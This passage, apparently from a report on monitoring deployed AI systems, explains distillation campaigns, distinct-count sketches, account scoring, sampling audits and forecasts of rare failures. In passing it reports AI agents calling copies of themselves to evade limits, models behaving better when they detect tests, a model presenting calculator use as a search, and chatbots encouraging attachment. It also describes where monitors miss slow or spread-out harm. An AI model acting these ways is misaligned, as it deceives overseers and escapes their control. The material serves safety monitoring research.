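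Independent investigators face the same problem. When METR examined the Hugging Face incident, it relied on AI to read about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the computing cost roughly $400,000, and that METR was left unsure whether its AI reviewers had reported accurately. At that price, about $300 per transcript, investigating the 5,000 cases that reach people each day in the example cascade would cost $1.5 million a day, and the AI reviewers' work would still need to be checked.

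## Patterns spread across accounts and sessions

Probes and model reviewers score one interaction or one agent session at a time. They miss some harm because each interaction is innocent by itself, and the danger comes from how many there are, who sends them or what they add up to. To find this harm, an operator has to combine records from many accounts, or from one account over months. Counting methods are more useful for finding these patterns than for finding a single catastrophic answer, because the patterns consist of many events.

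### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Some of the largest cases developers have described involve distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account.

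One typical prompt, which any business might send, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. Anthropic then used evidence outside the text to link the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, allegedly shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. In another case, one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

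Anthropic argues that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using them to develop weapons. It also has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its models.

The company later attributed a much larger campaign to Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that the company counted 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, each account averaged up to 850 exchanges a day, which is far more than a person usually types but normal for a business that runs software on the model.

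In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and spread the work over many providers so that no single one would notice. The agencies advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and to compare records with other providers.

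China rejects the accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

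Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This independently supports the American claim that distillation is happening, but it doesn't show who controlled the fraudulent accounts. The advisory also says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out later in 2025. Outsiders can't check the attributions, because the AI companies hold the payment and network records behind them.

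### Counting different senders

Suppose one account sends a prompt template 20,000 times, while 5,000 accounts send another template four times each. A frequency counter gives both templates a count of 20,000. The first might come from a program stuck in a loop and the second from a coordinated campaign. To tell them apart, the operator needs a distinct counter, which counts how many different accounts sent each template.

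An exact distinct counter has to remember every account it has seen. *HyperLogLog* (Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues, 2007) describes a sketch that avoids this by using a fixed number m of small registers, which start empty. Each time an account sends the template, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It hashes the account's name to a string of apparently random bits.
2. It uses the first few bits to choose a register. With 1,024 registers, this takes 10 bits.
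3. It finds the position of the first 1 in the remaining bits.
4. It stores that position in the register if it is higher than the value already there.

An account that sends the template again produces the same bits, so the registers don't change. High positions are rare. The first 1 comes at position 4 or later only if the string starts with three zeros, which happens for one account in eight. A register with a high value has therefore probably received many different accounts. The algorithm combines the register values M₁ to Mₘ into the estimate

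E = αm² / (2^−M₁ + 2^−M₂ + … + 2^−Mₘ),

where α is about 0.72 when m is large. If all 1,024 registers held a 3, the sum would be 128 and the estimate about 5,900 accounts. Practical versions use another formula, m ln(m/V), while a substantial number V of the registers are still empty. A template with one sender leaves 1,023 registers empty, which gives an estimate of 1.

The typical error with m registers is 1.04/√m, or about 3% with 1,024 registers. For the template with 5,000 senders, that is about 160 accounts. Halving the error takes four times as many registers. At five bits each, the 1,024 registers take 640 bytes, while a list of 5,000 eight-byte names takes 40 kilobytes. Operators can merge sketches from different servers by keeping the higher value from each pair of corresponding registers, and an account that used both servers still counts once.

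Computer networks had a similar problem. Flajolet and colleagues note that an operator who measures only volume may miss a worm in heavy traffic, but can see it by counting different connections, because worms spread by opening many of them. The same idea applies to several pairs of keys in an AI deployment.

| Key | Count the different… | What a high count might mean | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
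| Prompt template | accounts that send it | distillation or a shared jailbreak | an exercise set for a large class |
| Payment card | accounts it pays for | a network of false accounts | a company paying for its staff |
| Agent | servers it contacts | probing for weaknesses | ordinary web research |
| Instruction | agents that receive it | a malicious instruction spreading | a standard company instruction |

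### Finding the keys with many partners

A HyperLogLog sketch counts the senders of one template, but an operator usually doesn't know which template to examine. Keeping a sketch for each of 500 million templates would take 320 gigabytes, most of it for templates with only one sender.

An operator can save memory by replacing each counter in a Count-Min sketch with a small HyperLogLog. Each row then gives an estimate of how many distinct senders a template has, and the operator uses the lowest. Templates that share a position add their senders to each other's estimates, so a template with a handful of senders is hard to pick out, as in the original Count-Min.

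The operator can also sample pairs of template and account. It hashes each pair and keeps only those whose hash is in the lowest 1% of possible values. Repeated copies from one account produce the same hash, so the account that sent 20,000 copies leaves at most one pair in the sample. The template sent by 5,000 accounts leaves about 50, so the operator will almost certainly find it by examining every template with at least 20 sampled pairs. A billion different pairs leave about ten million in the sample, which take 160 megabytes at 16 bytes each.

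This method works well for large campaigns but badly for small ones. If ten accounts share a template, the sample will contain an average of 0.1 of their pairs, so it will usually contain none. Keeping every pair would solve this and take 16 gigabytes a day, which a large company can store. But the operator would then have to distinguish those ten accounts from the many groups of ten that share a template for ordinary reasons.

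This count also fails when prompts are reworded, unless the operator groups similar prompts before counting. Clio exposed a spam network in much the same way, by grouping summaries with similar meanings. The distillation prompts that Anthropic described were variations on a theme, so counting exact copies would have revealed only part of the campaign.

It is unclear whether AI companies use these sketches to find coordinated misuse. Anthropic says it has built tools to identify coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but it doesn't name the algorithms they use. In another field, Google's *Tracking Audience Statistics with HyperLogLog* (2021) extends the sketch so that a company measuring an internet audience can also estimate what fraction of it is spam.

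### Ordinary messages from false senders

In influence operations, people use false identities to sway public opinion. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a cluster of accounts, probably from China, used to write social media comments blaming new data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that opinion, so a monitor that reads only one comment can't distinguish a worried householder from someone pretending to be one.

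Distinct counting can mislead here too. If electricity prices rise, thousands of real people may ask a chatbot to help them write similar complaints, which looks like a campaign. A company that acted on the count alone would risk punishing people for sharing a popular opinion. It needs evidence that the accounts are linked, such as a common payment method or working hours that don't fit their supposed location.

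That evidence sometimes comes from outside the AI system. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed expert institute in Israel. The institute had a website full of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI judged that the campaign had reached fairly small audiences. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used fictitious journalists and a think tank.

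Reports like these show which patterns investigators found, but not how many they missed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. It describes its examples as the most notable cases, not typical misuse.

### Adding up one account's scores

People can also divide a dangerous task into questions that each look harmless. If they ask all the questions from one account, the operator can keep a running total of the account's monitor scores. A simple version reduces the old total S as time passes and then adds the new score x:

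S ← S · 2^(−t/H) + x,

where t is the number of days since the last update and H is the time it takes for old evidence to lose half its weight. The operator needs only the account's name, its total and the time of the last update. At 8 bytes each, 1.2 billion accounts take about 29 gigabytes, so an exact table is practical and a sketch is unnecessary.

Adding up raw scores gives heavy users high totals just because they send more messages. CUSUM avoids this by subtracting an allowance from each score. A more precise method scores each message by how much it changes the odds that the account is dangerous.

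Suppose that one account in ten million is being used to piece together a dangerous project, and that 30% of messages from such accounts look mildly suspicious, compared with 1% from other accounts. A suspicious message multiplies the odds that an account is dangerous by 30, which is far too little to justify an alarm on its own. Any other message multiplies them by 70/99, or about 0.71. The operator can keep a running total for each account by adding the natural logarithms of these numbers, which are 3.4 and −0.35. After 20 messages, six of them suspicious, the total is about 15.6, which means the odds have risen nearly six-million-fold and the chance that the account is dangerous is about 36%.

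Some harmless users regularly send suspicious messages, such as a toxicologist who asks about poisons every day. This calculation doesn't account for them because it assumes that suspicious messages occur independently in harmless accounts. If a billion accounts include 100 dangerous ones and 100,000 specialists whose messages look equally suspicious, selecting accounts by total score picks out both groups, and only about one selected account in 1,000 is dangerous. Still, a model reviewer can read the full histories of about 100,000 accounts instead of a billion. It can look for a sequence of questions that together complete a dangerous procedure, which the total score doesn't reveal.

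With a half-life of 30 days, a question from three months ago counts for only an eighth of its original weight, so a patient person can stay below the threshold. A longer half-life catches slower projects but gives specialists more time to build up high totals.

### Gradual harm to one user

Some harm builds up unintentionally over many conversations. A chatbot that tells a lonely user once that it enjoys their company probably does little harm, but one that says so every night might encourage the user to withdraw from other people. A monitor can't observe this harm directly, because it depends on the user's life outside the conversation.

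In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that may contribute to psychological harm. Examples include a chatbot claiming to be conscious, presenting itself as better than human company, and asking the user to stay because it would otherwise be lonely. They apply a simple classifier to an embedding of each response, and a language model then judges the cases the classifier passes on. On test responses labelled by a person, this cascade reached an average precision of 86% and a sensitivity of 76%. On a sample from WildChat, the classifier reduced the number of judgements the language model had to make by 97%.

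Akpinar and colleagues tested whether these behaviours recur by running the cascade on 705 conversations from a study of delusional thinking, with 6,237 chatbot responses in all. After the cascade detected a behaviour in one response, it was between 3.6 times (for claiming emotions) and 7.3 times (for encouraging attachment) as likely as usual to detect the same behaviour in the next. Privacy violations were too rare to measure. Different behaviours also tended to occur in the same response.

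The clustering in these figures might come from differences between conversations, perhaps because some users ask the chatbot to talk that way, rather than from one such response leading to another. Suppose a quarter of conversations have the behaviour in 20% of their responses, at random, and the rest never have it. The overall rate is 5%, but the rate just after a detection is 20%, four times as high. Either explanation supports keeping a total for each conversation, but stepping in after one detection to prevent the next would make sense only if one response leads to another.

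Clustering also means that an operator should set alarm thresholds from complete conversations, because thresholds calculated from the average flag rate could produce several times as many alarms as expected. If a detector flags 2% of responses and the flags are independent, two flags in a row should occur in about one in 2,500 pairs of consecutive responses. With the sevenfold clustering that Akpinar and colleagues found for attachment, they would occur in about one in 340.

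Akpinar and colleagues did not measure whether any user came to harm. They caution against using detections to judge individual users, and recommend validating the detectors on synthetic and public data so that staff don't routinely have to read private conversations.

### Problems between agents

Several agents can cause harm together even if each follows its own rules. Suppose one agent can read customer files but not send email, and another can send email but not open the files. If the first puts a customer's details in a summary and the second emails that summary to an outsider, each agent's record looks ordinary. To catch this, a monitor has to follow the information from one agent to the other. Agents can also deliberately help each other evade limits, as some of OpenAI's coding agents did when they called copies of themselves.

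Reviewing every combination of agents quickly becomes impossible. A system of 10,000 agents, the number that OpenAI used on one mathematical problem, contains about 50 million pairs. If reviewers have time to inspect 100 randomly chosen agents, the chance that they pick both members of a given harmful pair is about one in 10,000.

They can do better by inspecting pairs of agents that exchange messages. If each agent exchanges messages with ten others, there are 50,000 links. Inspecting the agents at both ends of 50 random links uses at most the same 100 inspections, but has a one in 1,000 chance of covering the harmful pair. Choosing links with suspicious content or unusual permissions should improve the odds. This is still a weak defence against a single harmful exchange, so a monitor should also check risky actions, such as sending data outside the company, wherever the data came from.

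A problem is much easier to find once it has spread. If a malicious instruction has reached 500 of the 10,000 agents, a random sample of 100 agents has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. A distinct counter could reveal the spread sooner by showing that the number of agents with the same instruction had risen from 5 to 50 within a few minutes. The counter would miss the spread if agents reworded the instruction as they passed it on.

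### Changed identities and lost histories

All these methods depend on knowing which events belong together. Anthropic found that the reseller networks replaced banned accounts with new ones, and each new account starts with a total of zero. Account limits still help, because creating accounts takes effort and often money. With a limit of four exchanges per account, collecting 16 million exchanges would take four million accounts instead of 24,000. Limits are less of a deterrent to somebody who needs only 20 answers.

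Operators can link accounts through payment cards, devices or network addresses, but a university or a mobile network may put thousands of strangers behind one address. Mistakes also accumulate when operators join accounts in chains, linking A to C because both share something with B. If links formed at random, an average of 1.5 links per account would join about 58% of all accounts into a single group useless for finding a conspiracy. Operators therefore have to ignore common addresses or require several kinds of evidence for each link.

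The harm from a mistaken link depends on what the operator does next. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillation requests to make them less useful for training. A researcher wrongly linked to a campaign might then receive worse answers without knowing it, and would have no reason to appeal.

When people spread an activity across several providers, no single provider can see the whole pattern. Providers could share sketches instead of customer lists, but HyperLogLog is poor at finding small overlaps. Suppose two providers each have a million payment cards on file. To estimate how many cards they have in common, they can add their two counts and subtract the merged sketch's count. With 1,024 registers, the merged count alone has a typical error of about 65,000 cards, so an overlap of 1,000 would be undetectable. The sketch also wouldn't identify the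 shared cards. Sharing exact identifiers would reveal more, but it would also expose information about innocent customers.

Histories may also be missing. If an operator deletes an account's total along with its messages, a project that outlasts the retention period looks like several unrelated ones. Stateless use, in which a business sends requests without identifying the people behind them, has the same effect from the start.

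Keeping and linking histories puts other users at risk. A person may ask about an illness in one conversation and a debt in another, and expect the two to stay separate. Linking them creates a profile that employees could misuse or thieves could steal, even if the operator stores only scores. A false alarm in one conversation can also count against the person in the next. All users bear these risks, but the benefit comes from the few accounts whose messages reveal a danger only when considered together.

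## Estimating failures that have not been seen

A monitor's records show which dangerous events it flagged, but not how many it missed or how many a new model will cause. Operators can estimate these numbers by checking a random sample of the traffic. If a failure is too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, they can measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate. Both approaches can help an operator decide whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards need to be, though neither finds the dangerous interactions.

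### Keeping a fair sample

An operator that wants a random sample of a million events from a day's traffic doesn't know in the morning how many events the day will bring, so it can't fix the sampling rate in advance. Reservoir sampling solves this problem. Vitter's *Random Sampling with a Reservoir*, published in 1985, describes a simple version and credits it to Alan Waterman:

1. Store the first n events.
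2. When event number t + 1 arrives, accept it with probability n/(t + 1).
3. If the event is accepted, use it to replace a stored event chosen at random.

After t events, each one has the same chance, n/t, of being in the sample of n. The next event replaces any given stored event with probability 1/(t + 1), so each earlier event's chance of being in the sample becomes n/t × t/(t + 1) = n/(t + 1), the same as the new event's.

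If the reservoir holds a million events and the stream contains a billion, only about 7.9 million events enter the reservoir. Vitter's faster algorithm therefore randomly chooses how many events to skip before accepting the next one. The operator stores only the sampled text and can check the sample at any time.

### What a clean sample proves

If a failure occurs in a share r of interactions, the chance that m random interactions contain no failures is (1 − r)^m, or about e^(−rm). This chance falls to 5% when rm is about 3. An operator that checks m random interactions and finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At this confidence level, 1,000 interactions without a failure rule out rates above 0.3%. Ruling out rates above one in 100 million takes 300 million interactions, and a deployment with a billion interactions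 a day would still have about ten failures a day at that rate.

The reviewer also has to judge every sampled interaction correctly. At a minute each, 300 million interactions would take people five million hours, so a model would have to do most of the reviewing. If the model recognises only half of the failures, the operator needs 600 million interactions. If it doesn't recognise that kind of failure at all, a clean sample of any size is no evidence that such failures are rare. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises readers to ask, when a trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

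Random audits can also show how much a cascade misses. OpenAI, for example, sends its model reviewer 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag. If the probes miss ten dangerous events, the chance that the audit includes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If they miss 59, the chance is 95%. If the audit finds no dangerous events, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the probes missed fewer than 59, provided the reviewer would have recognised them.

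That limit is the same for a million interactions a day or a billion, because the audit always covers 5% of them. If the rate of missed events is steady, thirty consecutive daily audits that find nothing lower the limit to about two missed events a day. If an audit finds three events, the best estimate of the total missed is 3/0.05 = 60, but the 95% confidence interval is about 12 to 175.

### Sampling where failures are more likely

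An operator can find more dangerous interactions with the same number of reviews by using stratified sampling, which divides the traffic into groups and samples some more heavily than others. Suppose a billion unflagged interactions contain 100 dangerous ones, and 80 of those are among the 10 million interactions that the probe scored just below its threshold. A uniform 5% audit reviews 50 million interactions and finds five dangerous ones on average. If the operator instead reviews all 10 million borderline interactions and a random 40 million of the other 990 million, it finds about 81.

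To estimate the total, the operator counts each event from the borderline group once and each event from the rest about 25 times, because it reviewed only one in 25 of the remaining interactions. Sampling the borderline group more heavily slightly lowers the chance of finding at least one of the 20 dangerous interactions outside it, from 64% to 56%. Skipping the interactions outside the group altogether would be a mistake, since they may include the failures that the probe doesn't recognise.

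Importance sampling applies a similar correction to a model's answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 tries, 500 tries have only about a 5% chance of producing one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample instead from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often. Their estimate from k answers x₁ to xₖ is

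(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, P is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and Q is the probability that the altered copy does. If 100 of 500 answers are harmful, and the copy is 2,000 times as likely as the original to give each of them, the estimate is (100/500)/2,000, or one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues make the copy by adding a vector to the model's activations that makes it less likely to refuse. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. They reduce this problem by mixing the two models' predictions and letting the original finish answers that the copy began.

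The tests covered five small open models and 313 harmful requests. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates. The tests also showed that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times.

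The method requires a judge that recognises harmful answers and access to the model's weights. Estimates of probabilities far below one in 10,000 are also hard to check, because 10,000 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer to compare with.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast failures in a large deployment from a test in which none occurred. They use each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model produces the behaviour when sampled on that query. Two queries may both get a refusal in a pass-or-fail test even though one has a p of one in a hundred and the other a p of one in a billion. The test would not show that the first was a near miss.

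They convert each p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A p of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, one in a thousand gives −1.9, and one half gives 0.37. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Extreme value theory, which SPOT also uses to set alarm thresholds, predicts such a line for many, but not all, distributions. SPOT estimates the shape of the tail from the data, while Jones and colleagues assume it. They justify the assumption partly by an analogy with how language models improve during training, which is suggestive but not a proof.

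To make a forecast, the researchers take these steps:

1. Measure p for each of m test queries and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share of queries above each, using 1/(m + 1) for the highest, 2/(m + 1) for the second, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares, which gives a and b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
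4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment.

At that point on the line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b. Since ln(1/n) is −ln n, the score that one query in n exceeds is

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a,

and the corresponding elicitation probability is p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). The formula printed in Jones and colleagues' paper has a sign error, with −b where +b should be. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct version.

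Suppose that a test of 1,000 queries gives a = −4 and b = −14.64. The correct formula produces these forecasts:

| One query in… | has a p of at least |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 11% |
| 1 million | 29% |
| 10 million | 50% |

The model would probably refuse even the most dangerous test query 999 times out of 1,000. Among a million queries, however, the operator should expect one that produces the harmful answer about 29% of the time. The printed formula would instead give the most dangerous test query a p of 99.5%.

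The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the one-in-a-thousand query still had a p of 0.1%, the one-in-a-million query would have a p of 50% with a slope of −3 and 11% with a slope of −6. Ten points give only a rough estimate of the slope, and the uncertainty grows as the line extends further beyond the test.

The same line gives three kinds of forecast. The worst-query risk is the highest p among the n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

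1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no query is dangerous by itself. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

### Tests on models from 2024

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract the answer. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

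Measuring p by repeated sampling would have taken a great deal of computation, so for most tests they chose one sentence containing the harmful information and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model but misses every other way of giving the same information.

For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest ten.

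| Forecasts of worst-query risk | Straight line | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were probably wrong by factors of thousands. Most of these errors involved very small probabilities, and forecast and actual probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average.

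A forecast that is too high is usually safer than one that is too low, so the 34% is encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of the upward bias to the shares assigned to the highest test scores, which make the forecast too high on average even if the tail is perfectly straight. Operators can't rely on this bias as a safety margin, because other errors push the forecast down.

A smaller experiment measured p by sampling Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times per query and checking whether the answers contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's p would exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. The average error in the worst-case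 probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the normal distribution. Choosing such an answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent.

### Queries that the test did not contain

The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. If people discover a one-in-a-million query and share it, it soon makes up far more than a millionth of the traffic.

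Small changes in wording can also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had roughly a one-in-eight-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the chance was 28% for one of the 25 rewordings. A test that includes only one wording of each request could therefore miss most of the danger.

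The forecast can fail even if the distribution stays the same. If one query in 100,000 belongs to an unusual type that easily defeats the model's safeguards, a test of 1,000 random queries has a 1% chance of including any of this type, but a billion queries contain about 10,000. The ten highest scores in the test probably all come from ordinary queries, so the line fitted to them contains no information about the unusual type.

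Schwarzer and Niekum found a similar problem with real prompts. Using WildChat prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, they randomly split 2,300 prompts into a test set of 250 and a deployment set of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for each question from the same instruction, which may have made their test sets more uniform than real traffic.

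The tail may also curve away from the straight line. The forecast is then too low if high scores are more common than the line implies, and too high if they are less common. More test queries help the operator detect the curve, but the operator won't see a rare type of query until the test includes one.

### Changing the model to make it predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum address this problem by training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly divide a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, make a forecast from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error on the deployment set.

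This training could make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Training without a safeguard made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise a task's risk score. With this rule, the forecast's squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest chance of a leak also fell. A version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of only 3.2.

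The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters. The training needs deployment-sized sets of tasks that resemble those the model will face, and it can't prepare a model for a type of query that nobody has thought to include. A model may also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer. They checked for this by sampling longer answers and found no leaks after training, but an operator would need such checks for every behaviour it trains against.

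### Estimating without access to the model's internals

Other follow-up work measures rare behaviour directly instead of extrapolating. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method for estimating the probabilities of individual rare events, and suggests using these estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Better inputs would reduce errors in p, but would not add missing types of query.

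*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare behaviour from prompts and answers alone. Its method, RareTrap, first defines a random way of generating prompts. It then keeps the prompts that caused the most severe behaviour, makes small random changes to them, and keeps only the changed prompts whose answers are still at least that severe. It repeats these steps, raising the severity threshold each time.

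If each of four stages keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent the worst 1/10,000 of the original distribution. If half of these reach the level the researchers care about, the estimated probability is 1 in 20,000. Direct sampling would need about 60,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Eshra and colleagues used RareTrap to measure how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method suits this behaviour because every answer has a length, so the search can move gradually from long answers to longer ones. It cannot progress this way towards a behaviour that has no intermediate degrees. The prompts are also artificial token sequences, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

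### Replaying old conversations with a new model

To predict ordinary failure rates, an operator can use its own traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
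3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Use a language model to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, repeat the count on real traffic and compare it with the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour had a median error of a factor of 1.5.

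The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the results, and compared them with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation came closer than the baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its overall score was no better, mainly because many rates had hardly changed. It did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the baseline in 8 of 11 cases.

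The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference from its real behaviour then had to come from flaws in the simulation, such as tools that responded differently, and not from changes in what users asked. These differences caused the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This supports the assumption that old queries represent new ones, at least for fairly common failures and successive versions of the same product. They caution that the assumption may not hold if a new model has very different abilities.

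Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to identify as tests, which matters because a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional test tasks.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls. A model trying to tell these simulated sessions from real ones mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

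OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At an estimated 4.3 billion ChatGPT messages a day, a failure just below that limit could happen more than 21,000 times daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, as in stratified sampling. That would help with known kinds of risk, but the operator still has to know which conversations are risky.

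### Decisions before the event

An operator can use a forecast to make decisions before a dangerous answer occurs, such as whether to release a model, limit who can use it, train it further or add a monitor that blocks answers. The forecast doesn't identify which user will get a dangerous answer or when.

Suppose an operator forecasts that a new model will give five catastrophic answers a year, and a blocking monitor would stop 90% of them. On average 0.5 a year would get through, so the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the operator would have to make the model 50 times less likely to give such answers, or improve the monitor until it stops 99.8% of them. Investigating accounts more quickly afterwards would not change either figure.

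Jones and colleagues' method is often wrong by more than a factor of ten, and even a tenfold error makes a large difference here. If the true number is 0.5 answers a year before blocking, the chance that at least one gets through is 5%, but if it is 50, the chance is 99%. A forecast this uncertain can still justify delaying a release, but it is poor evidence that a release is safe. The tests also covered deployments at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

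Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment. This needs very little memory, because the operator stores only the ten highest scores and the number of queries measured. Calculating p takes most of the computation, so the operator would probably do it for a random sample. If the highest scores rise faster than forecast, the operator can restrict the model before any query has produced the catastrophic answer. This works only if near misses with rising scores come before the harm. A new jailbreak that succeeds on its first use raises the highest score and causes the harm at the same time.

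## Traffic that is not watched and alarms that come late

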